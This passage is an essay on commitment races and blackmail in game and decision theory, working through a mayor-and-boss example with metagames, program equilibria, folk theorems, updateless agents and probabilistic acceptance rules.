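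Some readers reply that an updateless agent needn't hurry, because whenever a threat arrives it can do what it would have committed to earlier if it had thought of the case. Kokotajlo doubts that this is well defined. The agent is supposed to imagine its earlier self with its present intelligence, but that intelligence includes much knowledge of which threats exist, and it is unclear which parts of its mind the agent should leave out.

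### Refusing to look

A commitment can influence the other side only if they see it, so they might defend themselves by not looking. In the game of chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold cannot know whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out his wheel. A critic of Kokotajlo's argument suggested adding a scanner that beeps when the other car swerves. The drivers could then respond to each other's actions without responding to each other's commitments.

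Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold, who cannot react to anything. The critic pointed out that the driver without a scanner can still swerve, and benefits from not having one only if the other driver knows he doesn't have one. Kokotajlo agreed that such cases are messy but did not accept that the race disappears. Whether to bring a scanner depends on what each driver expects of the other, and if both wrongly expect the other to have one, they can still crash.

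They had a similar disagreement about agents who predict each other by simulation. The critic thought that either agent could break off communication by declining to simulate the other. But the other agent can still simulate the one that declines, and can see that it has chosen not to look. Kokotajlo therefore thinks declining to look resembles a commitment, because the agent binds itself to act on its prior beliefs and hopes that others will notice and adapt. I think Kokotajlo has the better argument, at least in the mayor's case. Leaving the video unopened does not make her safer from a boss who has already been hypnotized, because he will make his demand anyway. It makes her safer only if he knew beforehand that she would not watch and therefore avoided the hypnotist, in which case her refusal to look came first.

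The first mover can also keep its advantage when observing its action is optional. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the second mover can pay for a more or less accurate signal of the first mover's action. In one equilibrium, which involves some random choice, commitment keeps its full value. The first mover even earns more than in the standard version of the contest.

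*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) uses the blindfold to argue that nobody needs to hurry. The post considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain by simulating one another. It argues that an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided that it finishes before it looks at anyone else's and before its reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. If every agent does this, a threatener gains nothing by being quick, because its targets will have made up their minds before they see the threat.

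Within days the author had found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent that is still choosing its commitment could add an exception and yield to anyone who became immovable before learning that the exception existed. This seems to have no downside, because it avoids a ruinous fight with an opponent who is already committed, and it can't give anyone a reason to commit, since it doesn't apply to those who knew about it. But if many agents add the exception, those who commit early, without knowing about it, will win after all.

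## Can one side commit to ignoring the other's commitment?

If one side makes an exception for opponents who are already committed, the other side can gain by qualifying for it, and the first side can reply by withdrawing it. The mayor and the boss could go on like this for a long time:

1. The mayor refuses anyone who would leave a known refuser alone.
2. The boss blackmails even known refusers.
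3. The mayor refuses even bosses who blackmail known refusers.
4. The boss blackmails even mayors who refuse bosses like that.

Each step defeats the one before, but either side can always think one step further. Suppose each side writes down a whole number, and the side with the lower number gives way. If the numbers are equal, neither gives way, and the boss publishes. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because at least one side could have done better by writing a larger number. Now suppose they can also write "always", which beats every number. If one side writes "always" and the other writes a number, neither can gain by changing its answer. If both write "always", the boss publishes.

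The two hypnoses amount to writing "always" into each side's commitment, so we are back to the original two equilibria and the original clash. Someone who always refuses has nothing to add at step 3. Going a step higher helps only against an opponent who has left an exception.

### Policies about policies

Nigel Howard formalized this regress in 1971 in his theory of metagames. He wanted players to be able to respond to each other's choices even when they choose at the same time. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes his solution as an infinite hierarchy. At the lowest level, each player picks an action. At each higher level, each player picks a rule for responding to the opponent's choice at the level below.

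The hierarchy grows quickly. A boss who responds to the mayor's action has four rules: blackmail her in either case, in neither case, only if she gives in, or only if she refuses. A mayor who responds to those four rules has 16 policies, including the always-refuser's and the discriminating refuser's. A boss who responds to her 16 policies has 65,536 rules, and the number of mayoral policies at the next level has 19,729 digits. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why Howard's model found few applications.

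In the mayor's case, both equilibria exist at every level of the hierarchy, because every level includes rules that ignore the opponent. If the boss blackmails her whatever her policy is, no policy at any level gets her more than −10, and if she refuses whatever his rule is, no rule gets him more than 0. An outcome where the boss is certain to carry out his threat is still never an equilibrium, because he can always do better by dropping it.

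Metagames are better known as a treatment of the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one version of the dilemma in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2026). Each of two strangers can take $1 or give the other $3. Taking the dollar is better for each whatever the other does, but if both take it, each gets $1 instead of $3. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of the metagame, and calls this solution "descriptive, not normative". Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, had objected that metagames leave the underlying paradox unsolved, since both players still do better by being irrational. The metagame at least adds an equilibrium that both players prefer in the prisoner's dilemma, while the mayor and the boss are left with the same two outcomes they already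 disagreed about.

### Commitments that read each other

Vows can be circular when each side's vow depends on what the other does. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Circular vows can also allow more than one outcome. Suppose the boss vows to blackmail the mayor if and only if she gives in, and she vows to give in if and only if he blackmails her. Both vows are kept if he blackmails her and she pays, but also if he doesn't blackmail her and she would have refused.

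One option is to respond to the text of the other side's commitment instead of the action it leads to. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects (takes the dollar). A player who submits anything else loses the other's cooperation, so neither has a reason to change.

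Tennenholtz extends this to other games by writing one text for all the players. It specifies what each player does if all the texts match, and how the others punish a player whose text differs. Two such texts would work for the boss and the mayor.

| | Payment text | Truce text |
|---|---|---|
| If the texts match | Boss blackmails, mayor gives in | Boss does not blackmail, mayor would refuse |
| If the texts differ | Boss blackmails, mayor refuses | Boss blackmails, mayor refuses |

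If both submit the payment text, neither can gain by changing their own copy, because the boss would still blackmail the mayor if she changed hers, and she would refuse if he changed his. If both submit the truce text, the same punishments deter them from changing it. Each text is therefore an equilibrium when both sides use it, although the two differ only in their first line.

### Which outcomes the folk theorem allows

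Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a result about repeated games that many game theorists knew before anyone published it. They identify the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. These payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, produces them. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minmax payoff, which is the best they can do when the others try to keep their payoff as low as possible.

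The worst the boss can do to the mayor is blackmail her, and her best reply is to pay, so her floor is −10. The worst the mayor can do to the boss is refuse, and his best reply is not to blackmail her, so his floor is 0. Each can also guarantee this floor whatever the other does, the mayor by always paying and the boss by never blackmailing.

| Outcome | Boss, mayor | Can they sustain it? |
|---|---|---|
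| Blackmail and payment | 20, −10 | Yes |
| No threat | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of either | 10, −5 | Yes |
| Threat, refusal and execution | −1, −100 | No, both are below their floors |

The payoffs they can sustain form a triangle with corners at (20, −10), (0, 0) and (0, −10). The last corner is possible because the theorem rules out an execution that is certain to happen, but not every risk of one. Suppose the boss publishes with probability 20/201, or about 10%, collects payment with probability 1/201, and otherwise makes no threat. On average he gets 0 and the mayor gets −10, so both are exactly at their floors. They can sustain even this wasteful arrangement if each expects to be punished for departing from it.

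To sustain a lottery, both sides need to trust the draw. In the method of Kalai and colleagues, each player submits the name of a lottery, a secret number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, a rule adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses what is left to pick the outcome, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot change the odds. If they name different lotteries, each carries out its fallback action, which is the harshest punishment available.

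This construction lets the players coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's programs cannot do. In one game that Kalai and colleagues examine, the best equal payoff with Tennenholtz's programs is 3⅛ each, but this construction can give each player 5. The mayor and the boss gain nothing from this coordination, since the half-and-half compromise described earlier requires only one of them to toss a coin.

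Conditional commitments therefore allow the boss's preferred outcome, the mayor's, and everything in between. If the two sides committed in sequence, the order would determine the outcome, as it does in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, but here both sides submit their programs at once.

### Can a cleverer contract push someone below the floor?

The folk theorem would be less reassuring to the mayor if the boss could write a contract that depended so finely on hers that it left her with less than −10. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, examine this possibility in a model with a very large set of contracts. Players first write contracts that can restrict their own actions depending on the other contracts, then choose from the actions that remain. Peters and Szentes prove that, when everyone knows the payoffs and nobody randomises, the players can sustain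 a combination of actions if and only if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff.

The floor holds because a player can always submit a contract that leaves every action open. If the mayor does this, she can pay whenever the boss has bound himself to blackmail her, and so loses at most 10. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, finds a similar limit in a setting with many firms and customers. He proves that punishments can depend only on who deviated, and not on the contract that person wrote, so tailoring a punishment to that contract cannot make it harsher.

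Peters and Szentes also show how a finite contract can contain an endless regress. They start from tax agreements in which a state exempts another state's residents if that state has a reciprocal law. A reciprocal law exempts states with reciprocal laws, so the definition refers to itself. Written out in full, the law exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on forever.

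Their solution gives every possible text a number, its Gödel code. Suppose a template reads, "Cooperate if and only if the other contract is the text you get by writing the number __ into template number __," with the same number going in both blanks. If this template is number 812, writing 812 into it produces a contract that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Neither state has to write out the infinite series of conditions. The boss and the mayor could use the same trick to replace their endless list of exceptions and counter-exceptions, but they would still have to agree on what "cooperate" meant.

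In the published version, Peters and Szentes report that when players have private information, they can generally sustain a smaller set of outcomes than a central authority could arrange. The simple theorem applied here therefore doesn't cover a boss who alone knows how much publishing would hurt him.

### Programs that run each other

Comparing texts is fragile. Oesterheld points out to Filan that if two people write their programs separately, the programs may differ by a single space. Or one person may write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Either difference is enough to make both programs defect.

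A program that responds to what the other program does avoids this problem, and the simplest way for it to find out what the other does is to run it. But if each runs the other, as in the last of the five program pairs above, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) addresses this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies the resulting action.

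If two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain eventually stops. With ε at 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations, and the chance that it exceeds 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

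Programs of different designs can also cooperate in this way. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) pairs this program with one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The two cooperate and form an equilibrium. So in the prisoner's dilemma, people can write their programs separately and still do well, partly because cooperation is the obvious goal for both.

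The boss and the mayor have no such common aim. Suppose his program uses a default 5% of the time. Otherwise it runs her program and blackmails her if and only if she would give in. Her program also uses a default 5% of the time, and otherwise runs his and gives in if and only if he would blackmail her. The two programs make their random draws independently.

| Boss's default | Mayor's default | Result |
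|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Give in | Always blackmail and payment |
| Don't blackmail | Refuse | Never a threat |
| Blackmail | Refuse | Execution 26% of the time |
| Don't blackmail | Give in | Execution 24% of the time |

The programs finish running in every row, but they reliably produce one of the two equilibria only if their defaults already belong to the same equilibrium. In the third row, each program responds sensibly to the result of its own simulation. But the boss's chain may end at his default while the mayor's ends at hers, in which case he expects payment and she expects no threat.

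More elaborate simulations widen the range of outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that Oesterheld's original program can respond only to the opponent's last simulated move. It also fails in many games with three or more players, because each simulation can start two more. Their new programs share a source of random numbers, which lets them control how deep the simulations go and look back over several moves. With these programs, players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them strictly more than their floor. This result doesn't cover blackmail and payment, which leaves the mayor exactly at her floor, or no threat, which leaves the boss exactly at his. It does cover lotteries very close to both. If he blackmails her 99% of the time and she always pays, he gets 19.8 and she gets −9.9.

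### Why a clash is still possible

The theorem shows only that no equilibrium makes an execution certain. The boss and the mayor have to submit their programs without seeing each other's, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will choose programs from the same equilibrium.

Suppose the boss submits the payment text and the mayor submits the truce text. Each program detects that the other differs and carries out its punishment, so the boss blackmails the mayor, she refuses and he publishes. The same happens if each tries to accommodate the other by submitting the text the other prefers. In the method of Kalai and colleagues, naming different lotteries also triggers both punishments. When the two sides have different equilibria in mind, they carry out against each other the threats that sustain each equilibrium.

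They could protect themselves by submitting simpler programs. If the mayor's program always gives in, she never loses more than 10, and if the boss's program never blackmails anyone, he never loses anything. But each may have reason to hold out for more. If these two texts are the only ones the other side might submit, the thresholds are the same as before, so the boss should insist on his text if the chance that the mayor has also submitted it is above 1/21, and she should insist on hers if the chance that he has also submitted it is above 90%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she has submitted his text, and she thinks there is a 95% chance that he has submitted hers, both will insist and he will publish her secrets.

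Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "require a high degree of coordination" because there are so many of them. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, none of which takes effect unless both parties sign it. Without talking, the two would be unlikely to pick the same contract. Kalai and colleagues think talking would probably solve the problem, even if nothing said was binding. This is plausible when both parties prefer any of the contracts to no deal. The mayor wants the boss to leave her alone, so she has less reason to sign his contract, and he has no reason to prefer hers to walking away.

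In another interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a similar conflict between a person's AI agent and someone who threatens to report that person's online bank account unless the agent pays $20. The threatener may have a reasonable claim to the money. This conflict has the same two equilibria as the mayor's case and the same risk of a clash. The owner might try to announce first that the agent will never pay, and the threatener might then commit to ignoring such announcements. Oesterheld doubts that this resolves the conflict, because the two sides may commit at about the same time and each can ignore what the other has done. He adds that people often have conventions for choosing between equilibria, such as keeping to the right when they meet on a path in the United States. AI systems that have never learned to play against each other are harder to predict.

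## Should a refuser hold out against a threatener who committed first?

Some decision theorists, most of whom favour a logical decision theory, think the mayor should refuse the boss even though he committed before she did. They deny that his commitment is a fixed fact she has to work around. The boss went to the hypnotist because he expected to collect 20 afterwards. If he had expected the mayor to refuse anyway, he would have expected to lose 1 by going, and he would have stayed at home. He was therefore still a responsive threatener when he decided to bind himself. His decision depended on how he expected mayors to treat people who had bound themselves, and a mayor who pays such people gives them their reason to do it.

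Yudkowsky holds this view. He thinks commitment races happen only among agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed, and that nobody could get more out of him by committing earlier. Mikhail Samin, who has written about how logical decision theory handles threats, asks why the timing should matter. An agent that learns of a commitment can ignore that information if acting on it would invite more commitments of the same kind. Both would give in to some demands with a carefully chosen probability instead of always refusing, but they agree that a threatener should gain nothing by committing first.

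Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the threatener has a head start. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The agent knows this. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

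A causal agent turns down the chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. The researcher is predicting from his copy of the code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that copy. If the copy would pay, he will release the virus anyway, and an agent that couldn't pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that follows a logical decision theory accepts the rewrite, because the copy runs the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion. The researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus.

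He got the code first, but that gives him no hold over this agent. Unlike the boss, however, he hasn't bound himself to go ahead regardless. To apply the same reasoning to the boss, we have to go back to when he was deciding whether to see the hypnotist, and suppose he decided by working out what the mayor would do. In that case, a policy of refusing would have kept him away. If he would have gone anyway, refusing only gets the mayor's secrets published, and Parfit, among others, thinks that refusing in such a case is irrational.

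### Asking why the commitment exists

The argument implies that a target facing something that will not yield should ask whether its maker would still have made it if the maker had expected targets to hold out. If so, the target should take it as given and do whatever is best in the circumstances. If not, the target should hold out.

| What the target faces | Would it be there if targets held out? | Advice |
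|---|---|---|
| A boulder rolling down a hill by itself | Yes | Swerve |
| A boulder that someone rolled to make drivers swerve | No | Hold out |
| An agent that made itself unable to yield so that others would | No | Hold out |
| A messenger with no authority to negotiate | Depends on the sender | Treat it as the sender's own demand |

Samin doubts that swerving for a natural boulder counts as giving in, since no driver's policy affects how many boulders come loose. Drivers' policies do affect how many boulders a person rolls at them. An agent that turns itself into a boulder, as the boss did, is both the boulder and the person rolling it, so those policies still matter.

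One of Samin's readers suggested that agents wouldn't need to become boulders if they could send boulders as messengers, such as customer service staff whose job is to turn away people with complaints and never escalate a call. Schelling's example, quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, is a business that leaves debt collection to a professional agency. Pleading with the agency is useless, but the business chose to use it, and that choice may well depend on how debtors respond. Samin adds that a capable agent doesn't need to divide itself this way, because it can negotiate with limits on the terms it will accept.

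Some agents cannot use the test. The consequentialists described in *The Commitment Races problem* don't care how their options came about, so they swerve for both kinds of boulder. Kokotajlo himself doesn't behave this way. When a friend announced during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, Kokotajlo didn't comply.

The test also doesn't specify whose refusal has to matter. Samin says that an agent that becomes a boulder because it expects some possible agents to swerve is making a threat, even if it never thought about this particular target. Suppose the boss binds himself to blackmail the mayors of ten towns. If all ten pay, he gets 200. If one refuses, he still gets 179, so he would have bound himself anyway, and the mayor who refused loses 100 instead of 10. He comes out 11 ahead even if nine refuse, and loses only if all ten do.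 Samin's advice is good for a mayor who expects the other nine to refuse when she does, perhaps because they reason as she does, but bad for a mayor who follows it alone.

### A proposal from 2010

In 2010, FAWS, a commenter on *The Blackmail Equation*, proposed a version of the test. The Countess would refuse anyone who would leave a committed refuser alone. She would pay those who would blackmail even a committed refuser, unless they had made themselves that way because she pays such people. FAWS then gave a shorter version, in which she pays only irrational blackmailers whom nobody deliberately made irrational.

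Someone objected that this describes any ordinary blackmailer. FAWS replied that most ordinary blackmailers don't threaten people they know to be unblackmailable, so they aren't irrational enough to fit the description. Under either version, the Countess is neither an always-refuser nor a discriminating refuser, because she pays some unconditional threateners and refuses others.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose the boss had himself hypnotised to frighten a rival gang, and the hypnotist worded the suggestion so broadly that it covers mayors too. Under the short version, the mayor should refuse, because somebody deliberately made the boss an unconditional threatener. Under the long version she should pay, because his reason for being hypnotised had nothing to do with any exception that mayors make. The short version is cruder but easier to apply, since she can find out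 whether he visited a hypnotist more easily than she can find out why.

The short version also rules out the exception that damaged the argument of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. That exception covered opponents who became immovable before learning of it, so it rewarded haste. FAWS's Countess refuses even hasty agents if they bound themselves deliberately. She does worse for this whenever she meets one, because her rule won't stop an agent that has already bound itself in ignorance.

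### Passing for a boulder

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different problem. Samin had advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener and ignoring what is inside it. Dai pointed out that people do swerve for boulders, and for a charging animal they know is too stupid to model their thoughts. If refusers give way to nature, agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling anyone else.

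Another reader saw no difficulty, arguing that an agent that turns itself into a rock for one encounter and benefits afterwards was an agent all along, and that if an agent sends a rock, the target is dealing with the sender. Samin agreed. He added that a target can refuse to decide in ways that encourage others to become rocks, and that if it can't tell real animals from agents in disguise, it can hold out some of the time. He also asked for a realistic example of the problem.

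A similar dispute concerns dividing $10 with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. One critic argued that an agent following logical decision theory would settle for the remaining $1, so the rock was the more rational of the two. The reply was that a rock wants nothing and so can't win anything. If somebody painted the number to get $9, that person is the opponent, and the game began when they picked up the brush. The critic answered that the agent in his example knows what the game is and whom it is playing.

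These replies settle what to do when the rock's origin is known, but they help much less when it is hidden, and a threatener has every reason to hide it. The review of Schelling's book retells his story of two people who must find each other in rough country to win a prize. One of them announces by radio that he is on a hill and that his set can transmit but not receive. His partner cannot argue with him, so he spends two days climbing and crossing streams to reach the hill. The partner learns that the man on the hill broke the radio on purpose only after they have split the prize.

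The mayor may be in the same position. Suppose the boss says that the hypnotist did it as a prank, and she cannot check. If she pays, she loses 10 whether or not he is lying. If she refuses, she loses 100 if it really was a prank, and nothing if he is lying, because a known policy of refusing would have kept him from going to the hypnotist. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if more than nine in ten of the bosses who tell this story to mayors who pay are lying. If 85% are lying, a mayor who refuses loses 15 on average, so she does better to pay, and the liars profit because the other 15% are honest. If lying became common enough, mayors would do better to refuse, but to know whether that has happened, a mayor needs the information that the bosses are hiding.

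### Bandits who would attack anyway

The advice to hold out applies to threats but not to warnings. Yudkowsky has written stories about dath ilan, a fictional civilisation whose people refuse to give in to threats. Readers have discussed bandits who demand half of a village's wheat and say that otherwise they will kill the farmers and take it. If the bandits would do better by attacking than by going home with nothing, they are giving a warning, in Parfit's sense, and the farmers should hand over the wheat.

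One reader thought this weakened the policy a good deal. "Don't give in to threats" becomes less simple than it sounds, because the farmers now have to work out whether the bandits would really attack. The bandits know this, so they will act as if they would attack even if they wouldn't. The farmers must either call the bluff or submit to a demand that is technically not a threat, which is much the same choice they would face without any decision theory.

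This criticism is fair to the slogan but less fair to the theory behind it, which doesn't claim that refusing is easy to apply. The distinction also matters in ordinary life. Samin says that the agents he describes pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts a tenant can let the flat to someone who will pay. They would ignore a threat of eviction that served only to frighten them. He adds that the tenant should be sure the landlord hasn't altered himself to make eviction look worthwhile.

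With that proviso, the test covers preferences as well as commitments. A newspaper's offer to pay for the mayor's secrets could turn the boss's threat into a warning. But suppose he went to the newspaper himself and arranged the fee so that she would take him seriously. Publishing is now in his interest, so his demand meets the definition of a warning. On Samin's view, she should still refuse, because he would not have arranged the fee if mayors ignored such arrangements. However, she may be unable to tell this fee from an unsolicited one.

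### What a formal theory would need

Dai also asked Samin whether anyone could state a version of logical decision theory precisely enough to derive these recommendations. Another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky say at a party that this was an open problem. In a separate exchange about commitment races, Dai wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about particular games into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't resolve a basic structural issue. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have, and did not claim to have derived one from first principles.

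Functional decision theory illustrates the gap. To choose its decision procedure's output, an agent following the theory needs a graph of what else would change with that output. If the mayor's graph makes the boss's visit to the hypnotist depend on her procedure, refusing is worth 0 to her and paying −10, so she refuses. Without that link, refusing is worth −100, so she pays.

Both answers come from the same theory, which takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't yet clear how to construct such a graph, or whether the usual methods for causal graphs are adequate. They call inferring these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. What the boss should do also depends on his graph. If it makes the mayor's answer depend on his procedure, then under the theory he should threaten her. A graph that included both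 links would contain a cycle, which ordinary causal graphs don't allow.

The formal results are mostly about easier games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Programs that cooperate there when they can prove that their opponent will do the same rely on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that researchers have now formalised this kind of reasoning in the proof-checking language Lean. But the boss and the mayor lack the common aim that makes it work. Greater transparency can even make things worse. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues in which letting agents simulate each other encourages cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

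Kokotajlo suspects that no simple algorithm of the usual kind will do well here. He has considered instead an agent that maximises expected value but first checks each plan for signs that someone is exploiting it. This check would be a learned and revisable version of the test by origin. A clever opponent might still find a form of exploitation that it misses. DiGiovanni made the more basic objection that the check protects the agent only from exploiters who adapt to it, and some may have bound themselves not to. Kokotajlo replied that nobody would profit by exploiting such an agent, but he accepted that it could still come to harm and might be very unhappy.

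### Updateless agents with different beliefs

Updatelessness seems to let the mayor hold out without settling where the boss's commitment came from, because she follows the policy she chose before the video arrived. Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that this only moves the difficulty into the beliefs she based that policy on.

Soto explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the person running the game asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, provided they predict you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays, because it maximises expected value according to its prior, the beliefs it had before it saw the coin.

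People don't agree on a prior for crime bosses the way they can for a fair coin. Suppose two updateless mayors both believe that 40% of bosses would bind themselves only against a mayor who pays, but they disagree about how many would bind themselves whatever the mayor's policy.

| | First mayor | Second mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Bosses who would bind themselves regardless | 2% | 6% |
| Average loss from paying bound bosses | 4.2 | 4.6 |
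| Average loss from refusing them | 2 | 6 |
| Best policy | Refuse | Pay |

Both mayors then receive the same video. One refuses and the other pays, though both are perfectly updateless. Being updateless therefore means holding out against an earlier commitment only if you started with the belief that few threateners would have committed regardless. If the first mayor's 2% was a mistake, she must still act on it unless her policy allowed her to revise it as she learned more.

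Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He said that, for them, learning means responding to news as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his argument doesn't depend on such a fear. An updateless agent can decide in advance to let its actions depend on what it learns. This dependence lets it avoid some fights but also lets others exploit it, and no rule that works for every set of beliefs can tell it how much dependence to allow. It also can't look at all the information and then decide which parts to use, because that decision would itself depend on the information, and an opponent could exploit that.

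One reader suggested a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that everyone would adopt this compromise, because an agent that expected others to keep calculating and adapting could gain by committing before it had thought much.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way of playing that gives no agent a reason to try to be one step more sophisticated than the others. Soto replied that such a way of playing is already a standard of fair play, and that other agents might start from beliefs that lead them to a different standard. He also questioned whether greater intelligence would help. As a machine improves at Go, it can beat humans more easily but not copies of itself, and he thinks bargaining with other superintelligences is more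 like playing a copy. He gave a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races.

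## Can giving in only some of the time remove the gain from committing?

The idea of giving in with a carefully chosen probability comes from the Ultimatum game. An experimenter provides $10, and the proposer says how to divide it. The responder accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, neither player gets anything. A proposer who has bound himself to demand $9 leaves her a choice between $1 and nothing, much as the boss leaves the mayor a choice between paying and exposure.

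Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, considers a responder who thinks $5 each is fair. If she refuses everything below $5, she and a proposer who thinks $4.99 is her fair share will both get nothing. If she accepts everything, a proposer who can predict her will offer as little as possible. Yudkowsky suggests that she always accept a fair offer and accept an unfair one less often the more the proposer demands. If the proposer demands $6, she accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer gets just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. If the proposer demands $9, she accepts with probability just under 5/9. Yudkowsky gets these probabilities by raising 5/6 and 5/9 to the power 1.01.

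| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Responder gets if she always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5 |
| $6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $2 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $1 |

A proposer who demands $9 expects $4.97, whether he committed to the demand years ago or decided on it this morning. He would have done slightly better by asking for $5. The responder still gets, on average, more than half of what she would have got by always giving in, whereas a responder who refuses all unfair offers gets nothing from these proposers.

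The rule removes the profit from committing early, but it can't undo a commitment already made. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies the rule to pay and other everyday bargains, imagines a proposer who locked in a low offer before he knew whom he would face. The responder then announces that she will roll dice to decide whether to accept. Her announcement comes too late to change his offer, and she still has to decide whether to go through with the roll.

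Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a proposer who meets a robot that rejects any offer below $9. The proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. As in the test by origin, this limit applies only if somebody designed the robot.

The penalty for greed in the table is very small, and a few softer responders can outweigh it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, so a proposer who demands $7 expects $4.90, just under the $5 from an even split. But some responders are "doves" who accept it 90% of the time, which raises his expected gain to $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, he does better by demanding $7 from everybody. Yudkowsky thinks this may help explain why people reject low offers more often than his rule does. In one experiment he cites, people accepted 79% of $4 offers but only 27% of $2 offers, so demanding $8 brought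 in $2.16 on average. People accept $2 much more readily when they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more.

### From dividing money to pure threats

To apply the rule to other cases, let *G* be what the demander gains if the target gives in, *E* what he loses by carrying out his threat, and *F* what he would get from a fair outcome. If the target gives in with probability *p*, he expects *pG* − (1 − *p*)*E*. This is less than *F* whenever *p* is below (*F* + *E*)/(*G* + *E*).

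In the Ultimatum game *E* is zero, which gives 5/6 for a demand of $6. Samin works out chicken with the payoffs given earlier. It would be fair for the two drivers to toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would average 2. If one has instead committed to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97%.

A pure threat creates nothing to divide. If the boss makes no threat he gets 0, so *F* is zero and the bound becomes *E*/(*G* + *E*). For the boss this is the familiar threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the mayor can give in with any probability below it without making a threat worthwhile for him. The table shows the target's expected payoff against someone who has already committed and won't back down, when the target gives in with probability equal to the bound.

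| Case | Bound on giving in | Always gives in | Follows the rule | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, demand for $6 | 83.3% | 4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Chicken | 97.1% | −1 | −3.8 | −100 |
| Mayor, publishing costs the boss 1 | 4.8% | −10 | −95.7 | −100 |
| Mayor, publishing costs the boss 200 | 90.9% | −10 | −18.2 | −100 |

Partial refusal therefore helps the mayor in the original story very little. It leaves her 4.3 points better off than refusing every time, but 85.7 worse off than if she had simply paid. The boss risks 1 point to gain 20, so the mayor has to refuse almost always to make that a bad gamble. A driver in chicken can swerve almost always because even a small chance of a crash deters the other driver. Similarly, if publishing would send the boss to prison, the mayor can safely give in nine times out of ten.

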